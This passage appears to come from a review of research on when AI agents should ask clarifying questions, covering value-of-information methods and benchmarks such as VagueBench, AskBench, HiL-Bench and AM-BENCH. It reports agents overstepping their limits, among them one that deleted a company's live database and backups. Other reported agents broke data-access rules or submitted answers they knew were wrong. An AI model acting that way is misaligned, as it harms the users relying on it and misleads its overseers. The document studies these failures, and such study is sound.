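The value-of-information agent did best at the three lower costs, and it didn't need retuning when the cost changed. But at a cost of 0.20 it did worse than an agent that never asked. An agent with accurate probabilities should not do worse on average, because it asks only when it expects to gain more than the question costs. The model therefore seems to have overestimated how much its questions would help.

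GPT-4.1's results also varied by task. In flight recommendation, the value-of-information agent asked 1.5 questions on average and did as well as an agent that always asked four. In online shopping, with a question penalty of 0.05, the value-of-information agent scored 0.52 after penalties, slightly below the 0.54 for buying without asking questions.

### Acting first and being corrected

These experiments end as soon as the agent acts. In practice, a user who sees a Friday booking can often say "No, Saturday", and if changes are free, making the booking reveals the right day just as well as asking would. REVOIR, the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, takes this into account:

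value of acting = expected payoff of the action + chance of a correction × (expected payoff of acting again − user's cost of writing the correction)

The agent asks only if its best question, after subtracting the user's effort, is worth more than acting without asking. A language model lists five possible intentions and scores how well each fits the conversation. The program turns these scores into probabilities and sets the chance of a correction at one minus the probability of the most likely intention.

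REVOIR penalizes user effort, measured in words. The user sets one budget for the words she is willing to read per message and another for the words she is willing to write. The penalty is zero within the budget, then rises steadily to 1 at twice the budget. With a reading budget of 100 words, a 150-word question incurs a penalty of 0.5, half the reward for a perfect answer.

The researchers tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous factual queries, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. A simulated user knew which reading was intended, and an LLM judge scored the final answer from 0 to 1. To isolate the effect of the measure, the researchers also ran a version of REVOIR that maximised information gain instead of the payoff. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, with the largest word budget:

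| Measure | Corrections allowed | Questions | Corrections | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | No | 5.57 | 0 | 0.553 |
| Information gain | No | 9.06 | 0 | 0.536 |
| Value of information | Yes | 2.58 | 1.27 | 0.562 |
| Information gain | Yes | 8.53 | 1.67 | 0.556 |

Answering without asking any questions scored 0.495. Value of information and information gain led to similar correctness, but value of information required far fewer questions. When the user could make corrections, the value-of-information version asked less than half as many questions as before, while the information-gain version asked almost as many.

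More reasoning did not make up for skipping the calculation. The researchers simply prompted GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, to reason and then choose between asking and answering. At the higher reasoning settings, it asked very few clarifying questions, and its answers improved little.

On ADAPT, a simulation of cooking tasks in which the user has hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions for this task satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR had access to examples of other users' preferences, and satisfied 49.5% without them.

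Relying on corrections is risky if users don't notice mistakes. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to read some of the conversations and say whether the final answer would have satisfied them. Of 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected, they would have accepted ten, and most of those ten conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. A real user might have left with the wrong answer, so the experiment may overstate how much an agent learns from corrections. A correction also comes too late if the agent has already sent an email or bought a non-refundable ticket.

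### What an interruption costs

Research on interruptions shows how much a flat price or a word count leaves out. Two Microsoft researchers, Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), measured the cost as the number of dollars a person would pay to avoid being disturbed. The amount depends on the kind of interruption and on what the person is doing, which software has to infer from signs such as typing, calendar entries and the sound of conversation. Then

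expected cost of an interruption = the sum of probability of each activity × cost of the interruption during that activity

If a user would pay $2 to avoid a question while concentrating and 10 cents otherwise, and there is a 60% chance that she is concentrating, the expected cost of asking is $1.24. People provided training data for a model that estimates this cost by watching videos of themselves at work and marking when an interruption would have been more or less costly.

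The price a person names for an interruption may differ from the harm it does. In *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption*, Iqbal and Bailey (2006) measured how long people took to resume their work after an interruption and tested whether the task's structure could predict the delay. Timing matters for AI agents too. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats asking a question in the middle of a long task as a value-of-information problem.

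Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, whether it is the first or the tenth, and whether the user can answer it with one tap or has to find her passport. They describe this penalty as a first approximation and note that their method could use a better one. REVOIR's word budgets account for length, but they add no penalty for short questions. In the tests without corrections, raising the reading budget from 100 to 400 words and the writing budget from 50 to 200 increased the number of questions from 1.94 to 5.57, while correctness rose only from 0.537 to 0.553. Many users would probably not think that improvement worth almost four more questions.

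### When the payoffs or probabilities are wrong

The payoffs in these studies are also partly arbitrary. Dong and colleagues set the value of a correct diagnosis at ten times that of a correctly guessed animal, and they gave a wrong diagnosis a score of zero, which ignores any harm it could do. An agent booking a real trip may not know whether arriving a day late would be a nuisance or would make the user miss a wedding.

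Rough estimates of the payoffs are often good enough, though. In the flight example, if the agent loses 3 points for asking, it should ask whenever the right booking is worth at least 10 points more than the wrong one, so it doesn't need to know whether the difference is 20 points or 2,000.

A payoff can still mislead if it leaves out something important. In the REVOIR experiments, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model, often did best without asking anything. It answered the question about Santa by listing the actors from several versions of the film. Such lists scored well because the judge didn't penalize length or covering readings the user hadn't meant. Listing several answers may suit a film query, but it doesn't work when an agent has to choose one action, such as buying a ticket for a particular day.

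Planning problems are an exception because a computer can calculate exactly which missing facts would change the best plan. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *From Questions to Decisions* that agents uncovered those facts only slightly more often than irrelevant ones.

As with information gain, errors in the agent's probabilities distort the estimated value of a question. An agent that is 99% sure of Friday when it should be only 70% sure values the question at 1.5 points instead of 45, so if asking deducts 3 points, it books without asking. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for medical diagnosis, where the payoff was highest.

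A model can also overvalue a question if its confidence rises whatever the reply. The rules of probability require an agent's updated probabilities, averaged over the possible answers, to equal its original ones. A language model that restates its probabilities after each imagined reply may break this rule. Suppose its confidence in Friday rises from 70% to 80% whichever hotel wing the user names. It then expects 70 points instead of 55, so it values a useless question at 15 points. Such errors could explain why the agent of Dong and colleagues asked too much when questions carried a high penalty.

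Both methods also look only one question ahead, so they can miss questions that are useful only together. Suppose the usual flight is worth 100 points. A cheaper one is worth 120 if the user has a transit visa and no checked luggage, and nothing otherwise. Each condition has an independent 50% chance of being met. Asking only about the visa never justifies switching, because even if the user has one, the cheaper flight averages only 60 points. The same is true of asking only about luggage, so each question on its own has a value of zero. Asking both is worth 5 points, because a quarter of the time the agent can switch and gain 20.

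## Tests of whether chatbots ask before they answer

Calculating the value of a question requires probabilities and payoffs, which nobody has for most chatbot requests. Test designers usually avoid this problem by deleting parts they choose from a complete request and giving the chatbot what remains. A simulated user holds the deleted parts and reveals one only when the chatbot asks for it. The designers then score whether the chatbot asked, how much of the missing information it recovered per turn and how good its final answer was. Tests for agents, such as HiL-Bench, also include information gaps that appear only partway through a task.

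### One request with its details removed

VagueBench, a test from November 2026, follows this method closely. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) began with over 100,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and kept 4,930 that were complete and detailed. Language models broke each request into an average of 1.36 goals and 4.63 details, then wrote two vaguer versions of it. The first makes the goal vaguer but keeps the details. The second also removes most of the details, leaving little more than a topic.

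In one example, the chatbot is given only "Palo Alto Japanese food". Five details of the full request are hidden: the user wants a restaurant recommendation, and the restaurant should be near University Avenue in downtown Palo Alto, suit a business meal, cost about $120 a person and preferably have a private room.

If the chatbot asks which area the user wants to eat in, the simulated user names University Avenue. If it asks about the area and the occasion together, the user gives both. If it asks a vague question about "any requirements", the user gives only the occasion, and if it asks about parking, the user gives a reply such as "you decide for me". The dialogue ends when the chatbot answers, has recovered everything or reaches ten turns.

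VagueBench has three scores. The first is the share of requests on which the chatbot's opening reply is a question. The second is the number of hidden pieces recovered per turn, counting only dialogues in which the chatbot asked. A chatbot that asks about area and occasion, then budget, then parking recovers three pieces in three turns and scores 1. The third compares the final answer with the full request. It combines recall, which falls if the answer ignores the $120 budget, with precision, which falls if the answer assumes a budget of $50 instead.

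The second score counts turns, not the user's effort. A single message asking for the area, occasion, budget and seating would recover four pieces of information in one turn, but the user would have to answer four questions.

### How often models ask

Zhang and colleagues set aside 250 of the requests for testing and ran seven models on both vague versions of each:

| Model | Asked when the goal was vague | Asked when most details were missing too |
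|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Every model asked questions on fewer than 11% of the vague requests. Size made little difference among the four open models. The smallest asked on 3 in 250 of the vaguest requests, and the largest on 9 in 250. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low rates to training that rewards direct answers, an explanation that a later section examines.

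However, a low rate of asking isn't always a fault. VagueBench sorts each opening reply into "ask" or "answer", so it has no separate category for a reply that lists a few Japanese restaurants and offers to narrow them down by price. OpenAI's Model Spec recommends that kind of reply for many incomplete requests. The missing information in the goal-only version is also often easy to guess. In another of the paper's examples, the word "summarize" is removed, but the rest of the request still makes clear that the user wants five bullet points about an article's economic implications.

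Two graduate students judged that at least 96% of the vague requests they were shown called for a clarifying question. But they saw each vague request next to the original, which made any missing information obvious.

The deleted details may also differ from the ones people leave out themselves. Someone who types "Palo Alto Japanese food" may have no budget in mind, or may want to see some options first. The simulated user always has a definite preference, because the original request came from a person who had already decided and written it down. The researchers also discarded about 6% of the assistant's requests because they had too few details to delete, and those may be the best examples of what people naturally omit.

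*A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2025) deals with part of this problem in a test on supply chains by marking each detail as mandatory or optional. For example, a question about a sales forecast must include a date, but it needn't name a product, and if asked for one, the simulated user can reply "all products".

### Whether the missing piece matters

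*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, February 2026) introduces AskBench, which applies this method to exam questions with known right answers. The questions come from four existing tests of mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning. One describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain, and the task is to diagnose him from his heart trace. The shortened version mentions only a patient with chest pain. A checklist gives the details the model needs to find out: the patient's age, his medical history, the sudden onset and what the trace shows.

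A single language model acts as both judge and simulated user. It decides whether each reply from the tested model is a question or a final answer, reveals the information the tested model asks for, and grades the result. The tested model has three turns and must answer on the last. The researchers report its accuracy and how often it obtained every checkpoint before answering.

Gemini 2.5 Pro obtained all the deleted details in 12% of the dialogues, yet it answered 57% of the questions correctly. Many of the details were therefore unnecessary, or the model could guess them. A checkpoint list counts such details as needed even when learning them would not change the answer, so it overstates how much a model should ask if questions are judged by their value of information.

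QuestBench avoids this problem by using reasoning problems that one more fact would make solvable. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, give the example of Janet, who had some eggs and ate one. How many does she have now? The calculation is:

eggs now = eggs at the start − eggs eaten

The model chooses from a list: ask nothing, ask how many eggs Janet had at the start, or ask how many she ate. Only the number at the start is both unknown and enough to finish the calculation. A program can check this for every option, so any question whose answer would make the problem solvable counts as correct.

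The models tested, from 2024 and early 2025, chose the right question more than 80% of the time on school mathematics. On logic puzzles and on planning problems about stacking blocks, the best models did so only 40–50% of the time. Models often picked the wrong question even for problems they could solve when given all the information. The mathematics problems had 3.5 options on average, compared with 38 for logic and 46 for planning, so the scores don't show how much of the difference between problem types comes from the reasoning itself.

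Choosing a question from a list is also easier than thinking of one, as it was for people playing Battleship. When Zhao and colleagues turned QuestBench's mathematics problems into open dialogues, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right final answer in 35% of them and GPT-4.1 in 32%. These results and QuestBench's own come from different models and scoring rules, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much harder it is to write a question than to choose one.

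### Training models on deleted requests

These tests can also supply training data, because the designer knows which questions would recover missing information. DialogGRPO, the training method Zhang and colleagues developed alongside VagueBench, gives each question its own reward. It adapts GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same request.

Before training, the researchers map out many possible dialogues for each request. Each point on the map represents the pieces recovered so far. At each point, a separate model that can see the hidden pieces proposes several questions, and the simulated user answers them. Dialogues that have recovered the same pieces by different routes merge into one point. Each useful question then receives

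reward = average final score of the dialogues that continue from it + a bonus for each new piece, up to a limit

The final score is the quality of the answer minus a small penalty for each turn. A question that recovers nothing gets the average value of continuing from that point, minus the penalty for one turn. The method compares each question's reward with the rewards of the other questions at the same point and trains the model more strongly towards the better ones. Training itself needs no simulated user, because the map already contains all the replies.

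The first part of the reward accounts for later turns, which should discourage questions that gain a lot immediately but lead to a worse sequence. When the researchers removed this part, the answer score fell by 0.06 to 0.07, but the number of pieces recovered per turn hardly changed.

They compared DialogGRPO with three other ways of making Qwen3.5-27B ask:

| Method | Asked when the goal was vague | Asked when most details were missing too | Asked when nothing was missing |
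|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Instruction to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts, which plans questions during the dialogue | 58.8% | 62.4% | 56.4% |
| Imitating the best dialogues on the map | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The last column shows that the instruction to ask made the model ask about as often when the request was complete as when it was incomplete, so the instruction was not the partial success the other columns suggest. Only the two trained versions distinguished incomplete requests from complete ones, and simple imitation produced most of the gain.

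DialogGRPO also raised the answer score, from 0.49 to 0.64 when only the goal was vague and from 0.38 to 0.67 when most details were missing too. Zhang and colleagues attribute these gains to the recovered information. But the score also rose on complete requests, from 0.58 to 0.74, where there was nothing to recover. Some of the improvement must therefore come from better use of the details already in the request. That could explain the entire gain when only the goal was vague.

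The trained model may also have learned to recognise requests that the researchers had shortened. On AmbigQA, the older set of factual questions, it asked for clarification on only 16.3% of the ambiguous ones, up from 1.1% before training. Another model, Gemma3-27B, reached 34.4% after the same training. Both models improved on unfamiliar material, but their rates were far below the roughly 90% seen on VagueBench.

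AskBench's training method has simpler rewards, which the judge assigns using the checkpoints:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asks about every checkpoint in one message | 1.0 |
| Asks about some of them | 0.8 |
| Asks about none of them | −0.8 |
| Answers too early | −2.0 |
| Gives the right final answer | 1.0 |
| Gives a wrong final answer | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

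Zhao and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. One learned from requests with missing information, and the other from requests in which the user confidently states something false. AskBench tests both situations, with 400 items each:

| Model | Missing information: right answers | Missing information: all checkpoints obtained | False claims: right answers | False claims: all claims corrected |
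|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 12% | 84% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 12% | 73% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 33% | 21% | 44% | 19% |
| Trained on missing information | 62% | 68% | 63% | 64% |
| Trained on false claims | 62% | 81% | 55% | 89% |

On questions with missing information, both trained copies slightly outperformed much larger models. However, the same judge model supplied the rewards and graded the test, so the copies may have learned what that judge accepts. This is more plausible because the copy trained on false claims scored 99.2% on ordinary medical exam questions with nothing missing, up from 65.3% before training and ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94.3%. Overlap between the training and test questions could also explain that jump. The researchers checked some final grades with other judges and found them stable.

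All 800 AskBench items have something missing or false, so the test can't show whether a model asks when it should just answer. The only needless questions it records are those asked after the model has covered every checkpoint. To check for over-asking, Zhao and colleagues used IN3, an older test for agents that includes some clear tasks. The untrained model answered all the clear tasks directly. The copy trained on missing information did so 62.5% of the time, and the copy trained on false claims only 50%. Every rate they report for clear tasks is a multiple of one-eighth, so there may have been as few as eight of them. Still, one would expect fewer direct answers after training on requests that always had a problem.

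A test with too few complete requests has a similar weakness. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) used IN3 to test its method of training a model to ask questions. The paper's percentages imply that 95 of the tasks were vague, so a program that always asked would have chosen correctly on 88% of the 108 tasks, compared with 87% for the trained model.

### Requests based on a mistake

AskBench's false-claim items keep the original problem intact but add mistaken steps or assumptions from the user, which the model should correct before it answers. As the table shows, the copy trained on these items corrected the most claims but gave fewer right answers than the copy trained on missing information. The first copy also asked needless questions in 46% of the dialogues.

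A stricter version of the test requires the model to ask a question on the first turn and answer on the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered immediately on 387 of the 400 false-claim items. It corrected every false claim in about three-quarters of them, but its accuracy fell to 1%, mostly because of the rule about when to answer. A user would probably be happy with a first reply that corrected the mistake and solved the problem.

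XYBench covers cases where people ask for help with the wrong solution to their problem. In an example from the announcement by Ai2, the research institute that led the work, a baker whose frosting won't stay on the cupcakes wants to make it thicker, but it is slipping because the cupcakes haven't cooled yet.

*XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,115 such requests, drawn from programming forums, other advice sites and the researchers' own examples. A language model wrote most of them (6,272) from how-to guides. On questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, the five models tested steered the user away from the mistaken approach in 47–60% of replies, compared with 79% for human answers. Given two ready-made replies, though, models usually preferred the one that dealt with the real problem.

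The comparison with people on Stack Overflow is somewhat unfair, because the researchers used the human answers to work out what each user really needed, then scored those same answers. XYBench also grades only a single reply, so a chatbot that asked "Have the cupcakes cooled?" would never get an answer, even if asking was the best way to help.

### Comparing a question with a reference

Other tests grade a question by its wording rather than by the information it obtains. Yang and colleagues compare each question with one reference question in two ways. A language model judges whether both are about the same missing item, and a program converts each question into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measures how close the two lists are.

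Suppose the reference question for the Palo Alto request is about the budget. A chatbot that asks which part of town the user prefers would fail the first check and lose marks on the second, although it would get credit on VagueBench for recovering a hidden piece. The similarity score can also be too high. On IN3, Qwen3-14B asked about the same item as the reference only 19% of the time, but its average similarity was 54 out of 100.

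Yang and colleagues also had experts and ordinary users compare pairs of replies. Ties were more common when their model faced stronger competitors, which suggests that people often find two different replies equally useful.

### Simulated patients and real ones

Doctors rarely get a complete description at the start, so a test that begins with very little information is fairly realistic. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) uses one model as a doctor's assistant and another as the patient. The assistant gets a multiple-choice question and the patient's age, sex and main complaint, such as a 40-year-old woman who is tired and sleeps badly. The patient model has the rest of the record, including that she feels hopeless and has lost weight. At each turn, the assistant either asks for more information or chooses an answer.

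The models always answered from the opening description unless the instructions gave them the option to ask. Telling them they could ask lowered accuracy by 11.3% compared with answering from the same description without any questions. Much of the difficulty was in deciding when to stop asking. The researchers then had the assistant explain its reasoning and rate its confidence several times before each decision. This improved accuracy by 22.3%, but accuracy was still 10.3% below that of a model that saw the whole record at the start.

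The models in this experiment, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, are now old, but the design separates the skills involved. In a later experiment with MediQ, *ALFA* (2025) changed only the model that writes the questions and kept the parts that decide when to stop asking and which answer to choose. Differences in accuracy could therefore be attributed to the questions.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study, reported a fall in accuracy from 94.9% to 34.5%. The study didn't remove any symptoms or test whether asking helps, but people often cite the fall as evidence of how much missing information harms medical advice. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, describe it as the effect of underspecified symptoms.

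The study gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors. They had to decide what kind of care they needed and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine. The two percentages measure different things:

- **94.9%** is how often the models named at least one relevant condition when the researchers gave them the full written scenario and no person was involved.
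- **34.5%** is an upper limit on how often people named at least one relevant condition in their own final answers after talking to one of the same models. The control group did better.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of the conversations, depending on the model, or about 69% on average. Roughly 26 points of the fall therefore came from the models doing worse in conversation than with the full text. The remaining 34 points or more were lost because people's final answers omitted a relevant condition that the model had mentioned. Only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct, so people had to choose among them.

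Better questions could help with the first part of the fall. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the opening message was incomplete in 16. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. But some models misunderstood what people told them, so missing information accounts for only part of those 26 points.

Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with language models playing the participants, and the results cast doubt on simulated users. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people using the same models. Nor did the simulation predict which scenarios real people would find hard. The simulated user in VagueBench is more cooperative than many people would be, and Zhang and colleagues accept that their reported gains are probably an upper limit.

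## Tests of whether agents ask for help during a task

An agent's wrong guess can do more harm than a chatbot's because the agent acts on it, whereas a user can ignore a chatbot's bad list of restaurants. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reported incident at the company PocketOS. The user wanted an agent to work on a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, but the instruction didn't restrict the agent to that copy. The agent deleted the company's live database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

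Agents also run into gaps that nobody could see from the request alone. A request to count the "quick pit stops" in a racing database looks complete until the agent searches the database and finds no definition of "quick". Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted gaps in tasks like this one for *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about roughly 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only about 11% when it had just the written request. VagueBench can't test whether agents ask about gaps they discover during a task, because all of its gaps are in the opening message.

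### HiL-Bench

Trinh and colleagues at the data company Scale AI took 300 complete tasks from two existing tests. Half involve changing the code of a large program, and half involve writing a database query. Human annotators then edited each task to create three to five gaps, which the researchers call blockers, for a total of 1,131. In 42% of the blockers, a necessary value is missing, as in the pit stop example. Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a query about "countries in the Middle East", which different lists define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics about northern California that names schools in the south.

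The annotators rejected any blocker that an experienced engineer could guess, such as a setting with a conventional value. The researchers kept a task only if models almost never passed it without asking and at least one model passed it about 90% of the time when given all the information. This avoids a weakness of AskBench, where many of the deleted details turned out to be unnecessary.

The agent asks for help by sending a question to a simulated colleague. A language model, Llama 3.3, compares the question with the list of blockers and returns the stored answer if the question matches a blocker. Otherwise it replies that the question is irrelevant. It gives the same reply to questions that are too broad, and no question can resolve more than one blocker. Llama 3.3 missed 9% of the questions that human labelers marked as valid.

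The main score, Ask-F1, combines precision and recall:

precision = useful questions ÷ questions asked

recall = blockers resolved ÷ blockers in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This kind of average stays close to the lower of the two numbers. In the paper's example, an agent asks 50 questions and resolves four of a task's five blockers. Its recall is 80%, its precision is 8%, and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. If it had resolved the same four blockers with five questions, its Ask-F1 would have been 80%.

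Ask-F1 doesn't reflect what the answers are worth. Suppose a task has four blockers. An agent that resolves all of them with eight questions scores 67%, and so does an agent that asks two good questions and leaves two blockers unresolved. Only the first agent can complete the task, because HiL-Bench tasks require every blocker to be resolved. The researchers therefore also report how often each model passes a task in at least one of three attempts:

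| Model | Task | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
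| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

All four models did far worse when they had to ask. Part of the drop comes from the rule that a single unresolved blocker fails the task. If an agent has a 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, and the chances are independent, it will resolve all four about 14% of the time. Over three attempts, it will succeed at least once about 36% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a recall of 61% on database tasks and passed 39% of them.

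### How the models failed

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed runs. The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task on average and usually kept working from a false belief. For example, GPT-5.4 was supposed to find "mentorship badges" but ignored the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another task, it relied on a database column that the documentation listed as nonexistent.

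Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only about a third were useful. It asked just 2.7 per software task. The researchers think models ask too few questions on software tasks because they have learned so many common programming patterns that a guess usually seems reasonable.

Claude Opus 4.6 asked between four and five questions on both kinds of task, but its precision on software was half its precision on databases. The researchers report that in 45% of what they categorise as its "alignment failures", Claude recognised that its answer was wrong or the task impossible and submitted anyway. They conclude that it detects uncertainty without acting on it. But the figure refers to nine of 20 database runs in which Claude had no way of asking. When it could ask, it did the same in eight of 20. These samples are too small to support a general claim about the model.

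### Training a model on HiL-Bench

The researchers also trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to ask better questions. They didn't use Ask-F1 itself as the reward because it gives only a single number at the end of a task. Instead, they used

reward = 0.3 × useful questions − 0.1 × useless questions + share of blockers resolved

A repeated question counts as useless. In a task with four blockers, resolving one adds 0.3 for the question and 0.25 for the blocker, so asking raises the expected reward if the question has at least a 15% chance of being useful. This encourages a model that rarely asks questions to ask more, but it still penalizes an agent that asks about everything. The agent that asked 50 questions in the earlier example would get −2.6.

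Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks of the same kind. *HiL-Bench*, Scale's announcement of the benchmark, reports that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on databases and 17 on software. The models also passed more tasks, although the reward didn't depend on passing. The copy trained on databases improved on software too, and vice versa.

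Trinh and colleagues infer from this that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve on its own. A simpler explanation is that the model may have learned to always ask something, because every task in training and testing had at least three blockers. That habit would also carry over from databases to software. Testing the trained model on tasks with no blockers would help tell the two explanations apart, since a model that had only learned the habit would keep asking.

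### Newer models and the software around them

Later models do much better. Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 ranks first on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 and Grok 4.7 with 76.0. These scores appear to be pass rates in percent, and their margins of error of over four points are too wide to separate the top three. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3 in the same ranking but had only 24% in the original paper for both kinds of task combined, so the conditions probably changed, and the newer scores should be compared only with each other.

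Newer models don't always score higher. Claude Opus 4.8 scores below Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores below GPT-5.5. The ranking gives only one score per model, so it doesn't show whether the leaders ask fewer useless questions or just more questions. Scale has published 200 of the 300 tasks, so developers could have trained on those.

An agent's tendency to ask also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and carries out its commands. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu et al., 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial harnesses. With default settings, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex passed 7% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code passed 3%. Some harnesses let the model ask questions while planning but strongly discourage or prevent them once it starts work.

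The researchers then gave the models a separate tool for asking questions and told them they must ask or they would fail. Codex went from 0.5 questions per attempt to 4.7 and passed 53% of tasks. Claude Code passed only 12% with the same wording and 15% with the best wording the researchers found. It responded more to a rule against inferring answers from the existing code.

However, these tasks always contain gaps, so they can't show whether the instructions also cause needless questions, as a similar one did on VagueBench.

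### Finished work that breaks the rules

An agent that doesn't know the goal often fails to finish, which the user will notice, but one that doesn't know a rule can finish the job and break the rule without anyone noticing. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares these cases using 48 office and programming tasks. Each task has one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Context means details such as which files to use, and constraints are rules such as which data the agent may not open. The study tested five models in four harnesses, with three attempts at each version, for a total of 20,160 runs.

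| What the request lacked | Finished the task | Obeyed the rules | Did both | Did both, if questions had been answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
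| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Averaged over the two versions with unclear constraints, completion fell by only 2 percentage points, but compliance fell by 73. When the constraints were missing, agents finished slightly more tasks than with the full request, but they broke a rule in every task they finished.

The 4.7% result shows that agents seldom check whether they are allowed to do something when nothing tells them not to. It would be unfair to call this disobedience, because the agents hadn't been told the rules and Huang and colleagues had given them easy access to tools for reaching protected information.

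The last column is an estimate because nobody answered the agents' questions. For each run in which an agent asked, the researchers replaced the actual result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of that task:

estimated success = share of runs that didn't ask × their actual success + share that asked × success with the complete request

These estimates assume that one question, on any subject, gets the agent all the missing information, so the true gains would probably be smaller. Even so, the estimated gain was only 3 points when constraints were missing, compared with 24 points when the goal was missing. Runs with missing constraints could not succeed unless the agent asked a question, so the 3-point estimate implies that agents asked in only about 4% of them.

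The harness also affected how often agents asked. With incomplete requests, agents in a harness called NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three harnesses. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna led the ranking on complete requests but came fourth and last on incomplete ones.

### Stakes and the cost of asking

Ji and colleagues built UnderSpecBench to separate the chance of a wrong guess from the harm it would do. It has 69 tasks in which an agent maintains software systems, for example by deleting old branches of a project or restarting a service. Each task has 32 versions, which differ in how clearly the request states the action, how precisely it identifies the target, and whether a mistake would affect a small test area or a shared live system. A program compares the system before and after each run to check whether the agent changed anything it shouldn't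 have.

The researchers tested five combinations of model and harness, with all permission requests switched off. The agents changed the wrong thing or changed too much in 27–46% of all runs, depending on the combination, and in 56–68% of the runs in which they took any action.

Unclear targets hurt performance the most. When the request named the exact object, 67.9% of the runs with an action were correct and safe, compared with only 8.6% when it used a phrase such as "the old one". The agents asked more often when the target was unclear, but still far too rarely.

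The agents acted almost as often when a mistake could spread to a live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). The researchers suggest that an agent with an unclear target has an obvious question to ask, such as which of three branches the user means, whereas danger alone doesn't give it one. But the stakes had only two levels and varied only in the wording of the request, so this test was weaker than the one for targets. The models included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger models may behave differently.

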